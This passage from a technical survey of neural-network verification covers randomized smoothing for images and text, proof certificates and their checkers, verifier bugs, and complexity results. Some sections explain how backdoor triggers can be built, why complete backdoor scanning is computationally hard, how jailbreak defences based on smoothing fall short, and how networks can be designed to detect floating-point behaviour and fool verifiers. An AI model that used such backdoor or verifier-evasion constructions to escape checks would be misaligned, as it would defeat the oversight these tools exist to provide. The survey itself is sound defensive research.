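| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 61% | 73.4% | 69.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 43% | 61.4% | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 22% | 39.2% | 46.6% |

Hedayatnia and colleagues tested 100 ImageNet images, so their 74% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. At radius 2.0, their lead over the earlier diffusion method they compare with is one image. Lei and colleagues tested 500 images. Their largest network took 1 minute 41 seconds per ImageNet image, and a smaller network using a tenth as many samples took 6 seconds. The slowest diffusion method in their comparison took 52 minutes.

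On CIFAR-10, a radius of 0.5 covers every perturbation that changes each pixel value by at most 2.3/255. The 62.8% certified at that radius is close to the 66.04% that α,β-CROWN proved at 2/255 without sampling error. Smoothing's main advantage is therefore that it scales to ImageNet and to much larger networks than exact verifiers can usually handle.

Lin and colleagues report a much higher figure for CIFAR-10, 75.2% at radius 1.0, for a network trained without noise. But their method approximates the network by a linear function near x, derives an approximate distribution of answers, and samples from that distribution instead of running the network on noisy copies. The confidence bound covers the sampling error but not the approximation error.

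Their own comparison suggests that this second error is large. For networks trained without noise, ordinary sampling found that the correct class won more than half the vote on only 8.4% of images, while the approximate method gave it a majority on 85.4%. Since 100,000 real samples measure the vote accurately, most of the approximate method's radii cannot be valid for the smoothed classifier.

Filtering noisy copies before the vote can also inflate radii. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) audits AuditVotes, a method that filters copies this way. AuditVotes computes its radius from each class's share of the copies that pass the filter, but its proof concerns each class's share of all copies.

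Suppose half the copies pass the filter, and 90% of those vote A and 10% vote B. The filtered shares give a radius of 1.28σ, but the shares of all copies, 45% and 5%, give 0.76σ. Some classifiers with these shares change their answer just beyond 0.76σ, because moving the input also changes which copies pass.

### Results for language models

Gaussian noise makes little sense for words, so smoothing for text usually deletes or masks some words at random. The perturbation set contains every text within a given number of edits. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) states the claim as a positive margin for all sentences within k character replacements, insertions or deletions. Smoothing methods for language models more often count edits in words or tokens, the word fragments a model processes.

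Suppose a method keeps s of a text's n words at random and masks the rest, and an attacker replaces d words. If none of the replaced words are among those kept, the masked text is the same as before the attack, and so is the model's answer. The probability that at least one replaced word is kept is

Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s)/C(n, s),

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from n. The attack can change each class's vote share by at most Δ. With two classes, the decision is safe if p − Δ is above one half.

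In a text of 20 words, keeping 4 gives Δ = 0.20 for one replacement, 0.37 for two and 0.51 for three. If p = 0.95, the guarantee covers two replacements. If 10 words are kept, Δ is already 0.5 for one replacement, so the method guarantees nothing. The model must therefore reach the right answer from a small fraction of the text.

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *CluCERT*, applied a version of this method to ChatGPT-3.5, replacing words with synonyms instead of masks. They used 2,000 examples from each data set, 1,000 altered copies per example and α = 0.05. The average certified radius was 1.58 replaced words for sentiment in film reviews (SST-2), 3.51 for news topics (AG News) and 1.16 for mathematical word problems (GSM8K). These figures cover word substitutions, not insertions or deletions.

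Even these small radii are probably too large. Before counting votes, CluCERT discards copies whose meaning differs from that of the main group, which raises the same problem as AuditVotes. It also multiplies Δ by a stability factor between 0 and 1, although the counting argument justifies only a factor of 1. A smaller factor assumes that the model behaves stably on the attacked text, which is part of what the guarantee is meant to establish. Finally, the radius applies to a version of the text that a language model has already shortened to its most important words. An attacker who edits the full text might change which words the model keeps.

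*AdaptDel* (2025) covers more kinds of edit. It deletes tokens at an adaptable rate and gives guarantees in edit distance, which includes insertions and deletions.

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) applies smoothing to the classification of prompts as safe or harmful. Its radius is the number of edits to the tokens that carry the prompt's meaning. If q is the chance that a random sample avoids every edited token, the framework requires the leading class to have a lead of more than 1 − 2q, whereas the counting argument requires more than 2(1 − q), which is larger by 1. At q = 0.5 the framework accepts any lead, even though the attacker may control half of the votes. Its condition therefore does not guarantee the decision.

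These guarantees cover a choice between fixed labels or answers, but not the content of a long reply. A jailbreak that rewrites the whole prompt or adds a long passage also falls far outside a radius of a few words. Large radii can be undesirable too, because the perturbation set includes edits that change the meaning. If a film review calls the acting "good", changing that word to "terrible" should remove the review's positive label, but a certified radius of one word rules this out.

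## What a certificate contains and how it can be wrong

A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it. A verifier's report that it has proved a claim is harder to check, because no single input shows that all the others are safe. The user must either trust a large program or have it produce a certificate, which is data that a separate, simpler program can use to confirm the result. For a proof by branch and bound, the certificate is a tree. Each fork records a split into cases, and each leaf holds a short calculation showing that its case contains no counterexample.

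### A certificate for the example network

The example network's margin is m = 1.25 − h₁ + 2·h₂, and a verifier can prove it positive by splitting on the sign of z. The certificate has one fork and two leaves:

- If z ≥ 0, then h₁ = z. Adding h₂ ≥ 0 and h₂ ≥ z − 1 gives 2·h₂ ≥ z − 1, so m ≥ 1.25 − z + (z − 1) = 0.25.
- If z ≤ 0, then h₁ = 0. Doubling h₂ ≥ 0 gives 2·h₂ ≥ 0, so m ≥ 1.25.

The certificate only needs to store the split and the multipliers, which are 1 and 1 in the first leaf and 2 in the second. The checker confirms that the two cases cover every input, that the inequalities hold for this network, and that no multiplier is negative. It then does the sums. The check does not depend on why the verifier chose this split or how it found the multipliers. Neither leaf uses the limits on x₁ and x₂, so this certificate proves that the margin is positive for every input, including those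 outside the square.

### The Farkas lemma

A theorem about linear inequalities, the Farkas lemma, guarantees that such multipliers always exist. Write a list of inequalities as Av ≤ b, where v holds the unknowns. Exactly one of the following is true:

- some v satisfies every inequality, or
- some list of multipliers λ ≥ 0 gives λᵀA = 0 and λᵀb < 0.

In the second case, multiplying the inequalities by λ and adding them cancels all the unknowns and leaves the false statement that zero is at most a negative number. In the first leaf of the example, assuming a counterexample exists adds the inequality m ≤ 0. Together with m ≥ 0.25, this gives 0.25 ≤ 0, so the leaf contains no counterexample.

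Checking a certificate uses only the easy half of the lemma, that suitable multipliers rule out a solution. The other half guarantees that there are multipliers to record whenever a linear program rules out a leaf, and the simplex method finds them as it runs. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) requires the multipliers to be fractions, so that a checker can add them up without rounding. It also attaches certificates to combinations of unit states. For example, a certificate showing that unit 3 cannot be on while unit 8 is off rules out every later case that contains this combination.

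### Proof sizes and checking times

*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) introduced proof trees of this kind and added them to the verifier Marabou. The number of leaves depends on the number of splits, which can grow exponentially with the number of units (*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, 2025).

A Marabou certificate contains lemmas as well as leaves. Marabou tightens the limits on units during its search and records each new limit as a lemma with its own proof. For example, if f = ReLU(b) and f is at most 5, then b is at most 5. Multipliers can prove the limit on f, but deriving the limit on b from it requires a separate rule about ReLUs.

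Most of these lemmas are unnecessary. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, trace each leaf's calculation back to the lemmas it uses and delete the rest. They then look for lemmas they can remove without losing the contradiction. In one of their examples, a leaf's inequalities add up to a quantity that must equal 0 but can be at most −2. Without one of the lemmas, the limit rises to −1, which still rules out 0, so that lemma can be deleted.

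The table gives averages per claim before and after this reduction. A proof's size is its number of leaves and lemmas.

| Benchmark | Size before | Size after | Checking before | Checking after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 302,021 | 52,890 | 66 s | 7.8 s |
| Control-system safety | 163,592 | 51,284 | 13.8 s | 2.6 s |
| Sentence classifiers | 55,067 | 10,119 | 5.9 s | 1.0 s |
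| MNIST digits | 49,202 | 8,820 | 1,633 s | 266 s |

The digit proofs have the fewest entries but take by far the longest to check, probably because the network is larger and each entry combines more equations.

Memory was a bigger obstacle than checking time. Without the reduction, 57 of 180 ACAS Xu queries exhausted 16 GB of memory. Deleting unused lemmas during the search prevented all of these failures and raised the number of finished proofs from 82 to 107, although 29 queries still ran past the five-hour limit. The leading tools in the 2026 competition settled ACAS Xu claims far faster, but they had better hardware and did not have to produce proofs. Ladner and colleagues list mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition.

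On one ACAS Xu query, Marabou ran out of memory in some runs, and in others it declared the claim proved but its certificate failed the check. Isac and colleagues suspect numerical instability. The claim may still be true when a check fails, since the error may be only in the recorded calculation. The 2022 paper suggests handing the failed leaf to a slower solver with more reliable arithmetic and inserting that solver's proof into the tree.

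### Checkers with proofs of their own

With a certificate, the user has to trust the checker instead of the verifier, as Cordeiro and colleagues note. Marabou's own checker is written in C++ and uses floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, so it too could have bugs or make rounding errors.

Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, rewrote the checker in Imandra, a system for both running programs and proving theorems about them. They proved that if the checker accepts a tree, the original query has no solution. The proof works upwards from the leaves. The Farkas lemma rules out a solution at each leaf, and a second lemma shows that any solution at a fork is also a solution in at least one of its two branches. The checker also confirms that every split concerns a ReLU in the network.

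Imandra calculates with exact numbers, which makes checking slow. On 276 proofs about a vehicle-collision network with 137 ReLUs, Marabou took 5.4 seconds on average to find a proof, Marabou's own checker took 0.003 seconds to check it, and the Imandra checker took 24.6 seconds. The 180 proofs about a robot controller with 32 ReLUs gave similar results. Both checkers accepted all 456 proofs. These were easy cases, since Desmartin and colleagues left out proofs over 5 MB and switched off the ReLU-based lemmas that larger problems rely on. Some of the slowness comes from storing vectors as lists, which better programming could fix.

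One can also prove the certifying program correct once, instead of having it produce a proof tree for each claim. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, did this in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Their method computes a Lipschitz bound, a limit on how fast the difference between two scores can change as the input moves. If the margin is larger than ε times this bound, no change of Euclidean length ε can alter the label.

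For the example network, the first layer can stretch a change in the input by a factor of at most 2, and the last layer by at most √5, so the bound is their product, about 4.47. Dividing the margin at (0, 0), which is 1.25, by this bound certifies distances up to about 0.28. The network is robust at every distance, so the certificate understates its robustness, but the calculation needs no case splits. Once the program has the bound, it can certify each output in about 8 milliseconds.

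Tobler and colleagues found serious errors in an earlier, unverified program for the same method. Halving one layer's weights and doubling the next layer's leaves the network's outputs unchanged, but after enough repetitions the program computed a bound that was far too small. It then reported that an ordinary MNIST network was correct and robust on 98.42% of test images at distance 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples for 8,682 of the certified images. A second bug made the program certify any output whose scores were all equal.

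Removing these errors barely reduced the share of outputs certified. On an MNIST network trained for this method, the verified program certified 95.74% of outputs at distance 0.3, compared with 95.76% for the unverified one. The Dafny proof still takes several facts of linear algebra as axioms, including the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the program cannot handle networks with bias terms. Tobler and colleagues also say that some floating-point problems remain outside the certifying function.

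*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) brings networks and certificates into the proof language Lean. Outside solvers can supply bounds, but Lean accepts them only after repeating the calculation for each unit. Of 30 claims about MNIST classifiers, the calculations within Lean proved 6, while an outside solver reported 13 as proved, without Lean checking its results.

Even those six results require some trust in software that Lean has not verified. The program that checked them used Lean's fast floating-point numbers, which Lean's core cannot reason about. TorchLean also includes an exact model of 32-bit arithmetic, but it is very slow. One training step for a controller took about 1,212 seconds with this model and 0.015 seconds in ordinary Python. George and colleagues list the graphics-processor code and the programs that import networks as other unverified parts.

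### Bugs in verifiers

Leading tools have produced false proofs. In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported proving every claim in a benchmark of vision transformers. The organisers later found that a problem with an external solver had made these results unsound. As Zhou and colleagues explain, no tool had found a counterexample to any of the claims, so comparing the tools' results could not expose the error.

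Their benchmark, SoundnessBench, avoids this problem by including planted counterexamples, and it revealed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. The full benchmark also contains ordinary claims, so developers cannot assume that every claim is false. Kaulen and colleagues report that every claim in the 2025 competition's version was false. Any proof reported there therefore probably meant a bug, but a tool that never proves anything would pass.

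The SAT ReLU benchmark tests whether a verifier reports counterexamples that don't exist or misses ones that do. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester generated 100 random logical formulas, half of which can be made true by some assignment of true and false to their variables. Each formula becomes a small ReLU network with one input per variable. The first output reaches 1 only if the formula is satisfied, and the second is positive unless every input is exactly 0 or 1. A counterexample is therefore an assignment that satisfies the formula, and the right answer for each network is known in advance.

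The 2026 competition counted incorrect results and missing counterexamples together. Agate had 955, NeuralSAT 94 and nnenum 58. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had one, and five of the thirteen tools had none. Not all of these are false proofs. Agate, which its developer describes as an early implementation, received no credit for any counterexample, so many of its 955 may be violations it reported without a valid counterexample.

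The counts can also miss false proofs, because the organisers usually detect one only when another tool supplies a counterexample. They plan to explore using known answers for benchmarks that have them, which would make SoundnessBench and SAT ReLU more effective tests.

The 2026 edition tightened the check on counterexamples. Earlier editions accepted an input as a counterexample if it came within a small numerical tolerance of violating the claim, so a proof and a counterexample for the same claim could both count as correct. If the constant in the example network were 1.00005, the lowest margin would be 0.00005. The claim would then be true, but the input (0.5, 0.5) would come within 0.0001 of violating it.

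Under the new rules, a counterexample's input must lie exactly within the perturbation set, and the organisers run the network on that input in a fixed software environment. If the output violates the claim exactly, the counterexample overrides any tool's reported proof. If the output violates the claim only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still receives full points, and tools that reported a proof lose no points. The reference run also rounds its results, so a case very close to the boundary could have a different result on another system.

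### What an exact proof leaves out

A certificate that passes a checker that uses exact arithmetic and has been proved correct protects the user from bugs in the verifier's search and from rounding errors in its bounds. However, the proof applies only to the network and perturbation set written in the query. If someone exported the network incorrectly or chose an unsuitable perturbation set, the certificate can be valid and still prove the wrong claim. The proof also does not cover rounding errors in the deployed program.

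Rounding can make a result depend on the order of operations. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴, so computing 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 1. Graphics processors often add numbers in an order that varies between runs, so the same network can give different outputs for the same input.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, show that an attacker can exploit this by building networks that detect the precision or order of operations and change their behaviour accordingly. Their networks misled every verifier they tested. Suppose an attacker adds the term 2·(s − 1) to the example network's margin, where s is the computed result of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴. In exact arithmetic s is 1, so the added term is zero and the proof that m ≥ 0.25 remains valid. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic,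 evaluated from left to right, s is 0 and the margin falls by 2. The margin's highest value on the square was 1.25, so the deployed network gives every input in the square the wrong label.

More precise arithmetic in the verifier does not help, because it describes the exact network even more faithfully. Szász and colleagues argue that the claim should instead cover every output the deployed program might produce:

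∀x ∀r: if x is in the perturbation set and r is a possible output on x, then r has the required property.

The second ∀ covers every order of operations the system might use. Szász and colleagues argue this claim is much harder to verify, and they know of no method that is sound when the order varies at random. They mention fixed-point arithmetic as an alternative because its rounding errors have known limits.

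Their networks prove that the gap exists, but an attacker designed them, so we cannot infer from them how often rounding invalidates proofs about ordinary networks. If rounding changes the scores by a millionth, a proved lower bound of 0.25 on the margin leaves ample room, but a bound of one ten-millionth does not. Relying on that room requires a limit on the rounding error for the particular network and machine.

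Rounding can break a simple property even without an attacker. The activation function SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases as x rises, but Manino and colleagues show that its 32-bit version can. At x = 15 it returns 0.9375, but at about 15.000003 it returns about 0.9374999. A proof that the exact function is monotonic therefore does not hold for the program.

Software verifiers, which analyse program code directly, can in principle account for such rounding. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on 912 C programs with known answers, ranging from single activation functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. Each tool had 15 minutes of processor time per program. On average, the tools gave the right answer for 11% of the programs and a wrong one for 3%, so about one in five of their definite answers was wrong. They could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time. Most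 of these tests used the tools' 2024 versions. Manino and colleagues also found that such tools have improved over the years, but unevenly.

Counterexamples can also depend on the implementation. When Manino and colleagues translated competition benchmarks into C, they could not reproduce the reported violations for 2 of 208 claims. Running the network once therefore fully checks a counterexample only if the run uses the deployed program and hardware.

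## How hard verification is

Branch and bound may have to examine up to 2^k cases for a network with k unstable units. Complexity theory gives strong reasons to think that no algorithm avoids this kind of growth for every network. The theory sorts yes-or-no problems into classes, and five of them matter for robustness claims:

- P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, which means that its running time is at most a fixed power of the input's length. Linear programming is in P.
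- NP contains the problems in which every "yes" answer has short evidence that a program can check in polynomial time. One example is whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true, since the choice itself is the evidence.
- co-NP contains the problems in which every "no" answer has such evidence.
- The second level of the polynomial hierarchy contains questions that mix both quantifiers. Σ₂ᴾ covers the form "does there exist a y such that, for all z, a condition holds?", and Π₂ᴾ covers "does there exist, for every y, a z such that a condition holds?" In both, y and z are short and the condition is quick to check.
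- ∃ℝ contains the problems that a polynomial-time program can turn into the question of whether some polynomial equations and inequalities have a solution in real numbers.

A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class can be translated into it in polynomial time, and complete if it also belongs to the class. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete or co-NP-complete problem would show that P equals NP. Most specialists believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it, so most of the hardness results below are conditional.

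### Evidence against a false claim

Checking a robustness claim is in co-NP if every false claim has short evidence against it. A counterexample can serve as evidence, but this requires a proof that it can be written with few digits. Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, avoids needing this proof by instead using an activation pattern, a list of which units are on and off.

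Given the pattern, each unit's output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Three requirements then become linear inequalities: x lies in the box, each unit is in its listed state, and the margin is zero or less. Linear programming can check in polynomial time whether any x satisfies them all. If there are more than two classes, the evidence must also include the class that scores at least as high as the correct one.

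For the altered example network, with the constant 0.75, the evidence against the claim is the pattern "h₁ on, h₂ off". Under this pattern, z lies between 0 and 1 and the margin is 0.75 − z. The linear program finds a z in this range, such as 0.9, for which the margin is at most zero, so the claim is false. One such pattern refutes a claim, but proving a claim this way requires ruling out every pattern.

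The argument covers boxes because their sides are linear. For a Euclidean ball, the last step is to find the point nearest to x₀ that satisfies the other inequalities. This is a convex quadratic program, which can also be solved in polynomial time.

### A network that counts satisfied clauses

To prove hardness, one translates logical formulas into networks. A formula here is a list of clauses, each of which joins up to three variables or negated variables with "or". Deciding whether some assignment satisfies every clause is a standard NP-complete problem, called 3-SAT when each clause has three parts. A small example with two variables is

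(a or b) and (not a or b) and (a or not b).

Only a = 1, b = 1 satisfies all three clauses, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false.

In the 2026 paper on security properties, Wurm builds a ReLU network that counts satisfied clauses. It has one input per variable, and its first layer computes a truth value t for each variable and its negation:

t(a) = 2·ReLU(a − ½) − 2·ReLU(a − 1)

t(not a) = 2·ReLU(½ − a) − 2·ReLU(−a)

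As a rises from 0 to 1, t(a) stays at 0 until a = ½ and then climbs to 1, while t(not a) falls from 1 to 0 by a = ½ and then stays at 0. The second layer adds the truth values in each clause and caps the sum s at 1, using ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1). The output M is the sum of these capped values over all clauses.

| a | b | a or b | not a or b | a or not b | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
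| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Fractional inputs never achieve a higher value than whole-number inputs can. Suppose we round each input to 1 if it is above ½ and to 0 otherwise. If a clause is false after rounding, every truth value in it was 0 before rounding, so it contributed nothing to M. Every other clause contributed at most 1. M is therefore at most the number of clauses that the rounded input satisfies.

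The formula now becomes a robustness claim. Every coordinate of the nominal input is ½ and ε = ½, so each input ranges from 0 to 1. For a formula with k clauses, the margin is k − ½ − M, and the claim is that the margin is positive for every input in this range. In the example, the margin is 2.5 at the nominal input and −0.5 at (1, 1), so (1, 1) is a counterexample. Adding the clause "not a or not b" makes the formula unsatisfiable. The margin is then 3.5 − M, and because M never exceeds 3, the margin is at least 0.5 and the claim is true.

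In general, the claim about the network is true exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. The number of units grows linearly with the numbers of variables and clauses, so translating the formula into a network is fast. A sound and complete verifier that ran in polynomial time would therefore decide satisfiability in polynomial time. Checking a universal claim about a ReLU network is thus co-NP-complete, and deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete.

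Katz and colleagues stated this result in the 2017 paper that introduced Reluplex. According to Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, Katz and colleagues claimed NP-completeness, and Sälzer and Lange proved it in a 2021 paper.

Because the problem is complete, NP would equal co-NP if every true claim had a certificate of polynomial length that a program could check in polynomial time. Most specialists doubt that the two classes are equal. If they are right, some true claims have no such certificate in any format, however well one trims the proof tree.

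### One hidden layer is enough

The clause-counting network has two hidden layers. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) proved that verification is co-NP-hard even with one hidden layer and one output. Earlier proofs needed either more outputs than inputs or an unlimited number of layers.

Their proof starts from a graph whose edges have positive or negative whole-number weights. It is NP-complete to decide whether one can divide the points into two groups so that the edges between the groups have a positive total weight. The network has one input per point and computes

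S(x) = the sum over all edges of w_ij·|x_i − x_j|,

which needs two ReLUs per edge because |u| = ReLU(u) + ReLU(−u). If the inputs are 1 for one group and 0 for the other, S is the total weight between the groups.

Other inputs reduce to this case. If we sort the inputs by size, each difference |x_i − x_j| is the sum of the gaps between the two values. S is therefore a sum with one term for each gap, which is the gap's width multiplied by the weight between the points above it and those below it. S can be positive only if some division of the points into those above and those below a gap has a positive weight.

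Shrinking the perturbation set doesn't remove the worst-case hardness. For a box of size ε around zero, let the margin be ε/2 − S(x). If some division has a positive weight, that weight is at least 1, and raising one group's inputs by ε makes the margin −ε/2 or lower. If no division has a positive weight, the margin is at least ε/2 everywhere. Froese and colleagues proved hardness for every input region that contains a ball, however small.

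### From quantifiers to complexity classes

The argument with activation patterns is a special case of a general rule. A formula that uses only addition, comparison and multiplication by constants can describe all of a ReLU network's values, and its length is proportional to the network's size. A 1985 theorem by Eduardo Sontag places sentences built from such formulas in the polynomial hierarchy according to how often their quantifiers alternate. Wurm uses this theorem to derive an upper bound on each claim's complexity from the claim's quantifier prefix.

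| Question | Prefix | Complexity for ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|
| Local robustness | ∀x | co-NP-complete |
| Monotonicity, non-interference | ∀x ∀x′ | co-NP-complete |
| Backdoor trigger, finitely many patch values | ∃τ ∀x | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
| Robust nowhere | ∀x ∃τ | in Π₂ᴾ, hardness open |
| Similar outputs for two populations | ∀x ∃x′ | in Π₂ᴾ, hardness open |
| A weight fault that causes an unsafe output | ∃θ ∃x | ∃ℝ-complete, even without nonlinear activations |
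| Fault tolerance | ∀θ ∀x | ∀ℝ-complete |

∀ℝ contains the complements of the problems in ∃ℝ, just as co-NP contains the complements of the problems in NP. Adding a second universal quantifier over inputs does not raise the complexity class, because a counterexample is then a pair of inputs instead of a single input.

A problem's prefix shows only that the problem is no harder than its level. Hardness needs a separate proof, and nobody has given one for "robust nowhere", so that problem may be easier than its prefix suggests.

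The choice of specification can also change the problem's level in the polynomial hierarchy. Wurm replaces exact non-interference with a specification that compares the outputs of two populations, which moves the problem from co-NP to Π₂ᴾ. The alternative, which uses only universal quantifiers and limits how far outputs may differ when public features agree, keeps the problem in co-NP.

### Backdoor triggers that abstain

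The hardness proof for backdoor triggers reuses the clause-counting network. The patch sets some of the formula's variables, and the rest of the image sets the others. The network outputs two scores, M and the constant k − ½, where the constant is the score for the attacker's chosen label j. A patch is a trigger if, with the patch in place, no choice of the remaining pixels satisfies every clause.

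In the three-clause example, suppose the patch determines a and the rest of the image determines b. If a = 0, the first clause is true only when b = 1 and the third only when b = 0, so M is at most 2 and always less than the constant 2.5. The patch a = 0 is therefore a trigger, but a = 1 is not, because M = 3 when b = 1.

Wurm concludes that a complete backdoor scanner needs more than a polynomial number of robustness queries unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, which most specialists consider unlikely. A scanner could test every patch, but the number of possible patches grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Testing every nine-pixel patch takes 512 queries if each pixel is black or white, and about 5 × 10^21 if each pixel can take 256 grey levels.

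The proof requires patch values of exactly 0 or 1. If they can be any real number, an attacker can set a patch variable to ½, which makes t(a) and t(not a) both 0. Wurm describes this as abstaining. The attacker commits to neither truth value, and the variable doesn't help satisfy any clause.

The formula "u or not u" shows how this breaks the proof. Both truth values satisfy its single clause, so no patch of 0 or 1 is a trigger. But at u = ½, M is 0, which is below the constant ½, so every image receives label j. Any other u strictly between ¼ and ¾ is also a trigger. The network therefore has a real-valued trigger even though the answer to the logical question it was meant to encode is "no".

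Wurm leaves open whether detecting real-valued triggers is Σ₂ᴾ-hard. A penalty on fractional patch values appears to settle the question. For each patch value, the penalty adds 6k times the distance to the nearer of 0 and 1 to the score M. Each truth value has a slope of at most 2 and each of the k clauses has at most three parts, so rounding a patch value changes M by at most 6k times the distance moved. Rounding the patch therefore never raises the penalised score, so any real-valued trigger rounds to one made of 0s and 1s, and the original proof works again. In the example, u = ½ now scores 3 and is no longer a trigger.

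### Uncertain weights

Without nonlinear activation functions, a network's output is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and linear programming can check its robustness in polynomial time. But Wurm proves that when the weights are uncertain, deciding whether some permitted fault leads to an unsafe output is ∃ℝ-complete even for these networks.

Suppose an input of 1 passes through two connections that share a weight θ, which can lie anywhere between 1 and 2. The output is θ². If an output of 2 counts as a fault, the fault occurs only at θ = √2, which is irrational, so a list of rational weights cannot always show that a fault exists. With more connections, a network can encode systems of equations. In Wurm's construction, a weight used on two connections forces the product of two values to equal 1, and conditions on the outputs force some values to be sums of others. These two kinds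 of equation are enough for ∃ℝ-hardness.

The result holds even when the tolerance on each weight shrinks as the network grows, so more precise hardware does not make verification easier in the worst case. The result also means that no general method can rewrite such questions as polynomial-size mixed-integer programs unless ∃ℝ equals NP. The proof requires weights shared by two connections, as in convolutional layers. The complexity is unknown when each weight appears only once, or when only one weight can be faulty.

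### Finite precision

Deployed networks round their numbers. In 2021, Henzinger and colleagues proved that a version of the verification problem is PSPACE-hard, which seemed to show that rounding makes verification much harder. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and it includes every class defined so far.

Alsmann and colleagues show that finding a counterexample remains NP-complete for a rounded network with linear conditions on inputs and outputs, so rounding is not the cause of the difficulty. If the number format is fixed, the counterexample input is itself the evidence. It has a limited number of digits, and a program can check it by running the network.

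The verification problem becomes PSPACE-complete for fixed-point numbers when the conditions can refer to individual bits and the number format is part of the problem description. Specifying a length of 1,000,000 bits takes only seven digits, so a counterexample can be exponentially longer than the problem description. The exact complexity for general floating-point formats is still open.

Two problems in the same complexity class can differ greatly in running time, so Alsmann and colleagues are too optimistic when they infer that sound tools for rounded networks are feasible without asymptotic overhead. The linear programs that speed up exact verification do not describe rounding.

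The claim that Szász and colleagues proposed, which covers every order in which a machine might add its numbers, is also in co-NP for a fixed number format. A counterexample consists of an input and an order of operations, and both are short. The claim is hard to verify because good bounding methods are lacking, not because it is in a higher complexity class.

### Networks applied repeatedly

A network that steers a vehicle runs again at every time step. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, published in November, study ReLU networks whose output becomes their next input. Four units per layer are enough to simulate any computer program. The complexity of deciding whether some starting point ever leads to a given region depends on the limit on the number of steps:

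- If the limit is at most polynomial in the size of the question, the problem is NP-complete.
- If the limit is a number in ordinary binary notation, it can be exponentially large, and the problem is NEXP-complete. NEXP is the counterpart of NP for exponential time. These problems are known not to have polynomial-time algorithms, whether or not P equals NP.
- If there is no limit, the problem is undecidable, which means that no program answers it correctly for every network.

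The construction stores a program's memory in the base-4 digits of a number, using the digit 1 for a 0 bit and the digit 3 for a 1 bit. For example, the bits 1, 0 become 3/4 + 1/16 = 0.8125. Multiplying by 4 and subtracting the leading digit, 3, leaves 0.25, which stores the remaining bit. Numbers starting with 1 lie between 0.25 and 0.5, and numbers starting with 3 are at least 0.75, so a continuous function can separate them.

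Most points in a box do not encode a valid memory, so the network uses one of its four values to permanently flag any starting point whose simulation reads an invalid digit. The result therefore applies to the boxes that verifiers use, not only to carefully chosen points.

Each step stretches distances by a factor of 4, which ordinary controllers might not do. Bournez and colleagues believe that networks that never increase distances avoid the NEXP-complete and undecidable cases, but have not proved it. Verifying even a single run of a width-4 network is NP-complete if the network can have many layers.

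### Smooth activations and transformers

Exact claims about sigmoid networks involve the exponential function, and nobody knows whether an algorithm can decide all statements about real numbers that include it.

Bournez and colleagues make the problem manageable by allowing a tolerance δ. The task is then only to distinguish networks that can come within δ of the unsafe region from those that always stay more than 2δ away. With six units per layer, this problem is NP-complete for sigmoid, tanh, GELU and other common smooth activations.

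Their theorem does not cover softmax or attention, but some of the hardness carries over to transformers. In a transformer with ReLU feedforward layers and no normalisation, setting the attention layers' output weights to zero leaves a network that contains the one-hidden-layer case. A complete verifier for all such transformers would therefore have to solve a co-NP-hard problem. The proof that the problem is in co-NP does not extend to transformers, because softmax uses exponentials and attention multiplies quantities that depend on the input.

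### Approximate bounds and few inputs

Exact minimum margins are hard to compute, and bounds of guaranteed quality can be hard to compute too. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that approximating a ReLU network's maximum within any constant factor is NP-hard. The graph network above shows why, because the largest value of S on the box is 0 if no division has a positive weight and positive otherwise, so an estimate within any constant factor would distinguish the two cases.

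Bournez and colleagues prove a similar result for absolute errors. For width-4 networks whose outputs lie between 0 and 1, computing the worst-case output to within any error below ¼ is NP-hard. The barriers for convex relaxations described earlier apply to particular methods, but these results imply that, if P and NP differ, every polynomial-time bounding method is loose on some networks.

Networks with few inputs and few layers are easier to verify in theory. An algorithm can list every region on which the network is linear and solve a linear program for each. With d inputs and L hidden layers of n units, this takes about n^(L·d) steps, which is polynomial in n if L and d are fixed. This bound has little practical value even for the ACAS Xu networks, which have five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 units, because 50^30 is about 10^51. Yet branch and bound settles many claims about these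 networks in seconds.

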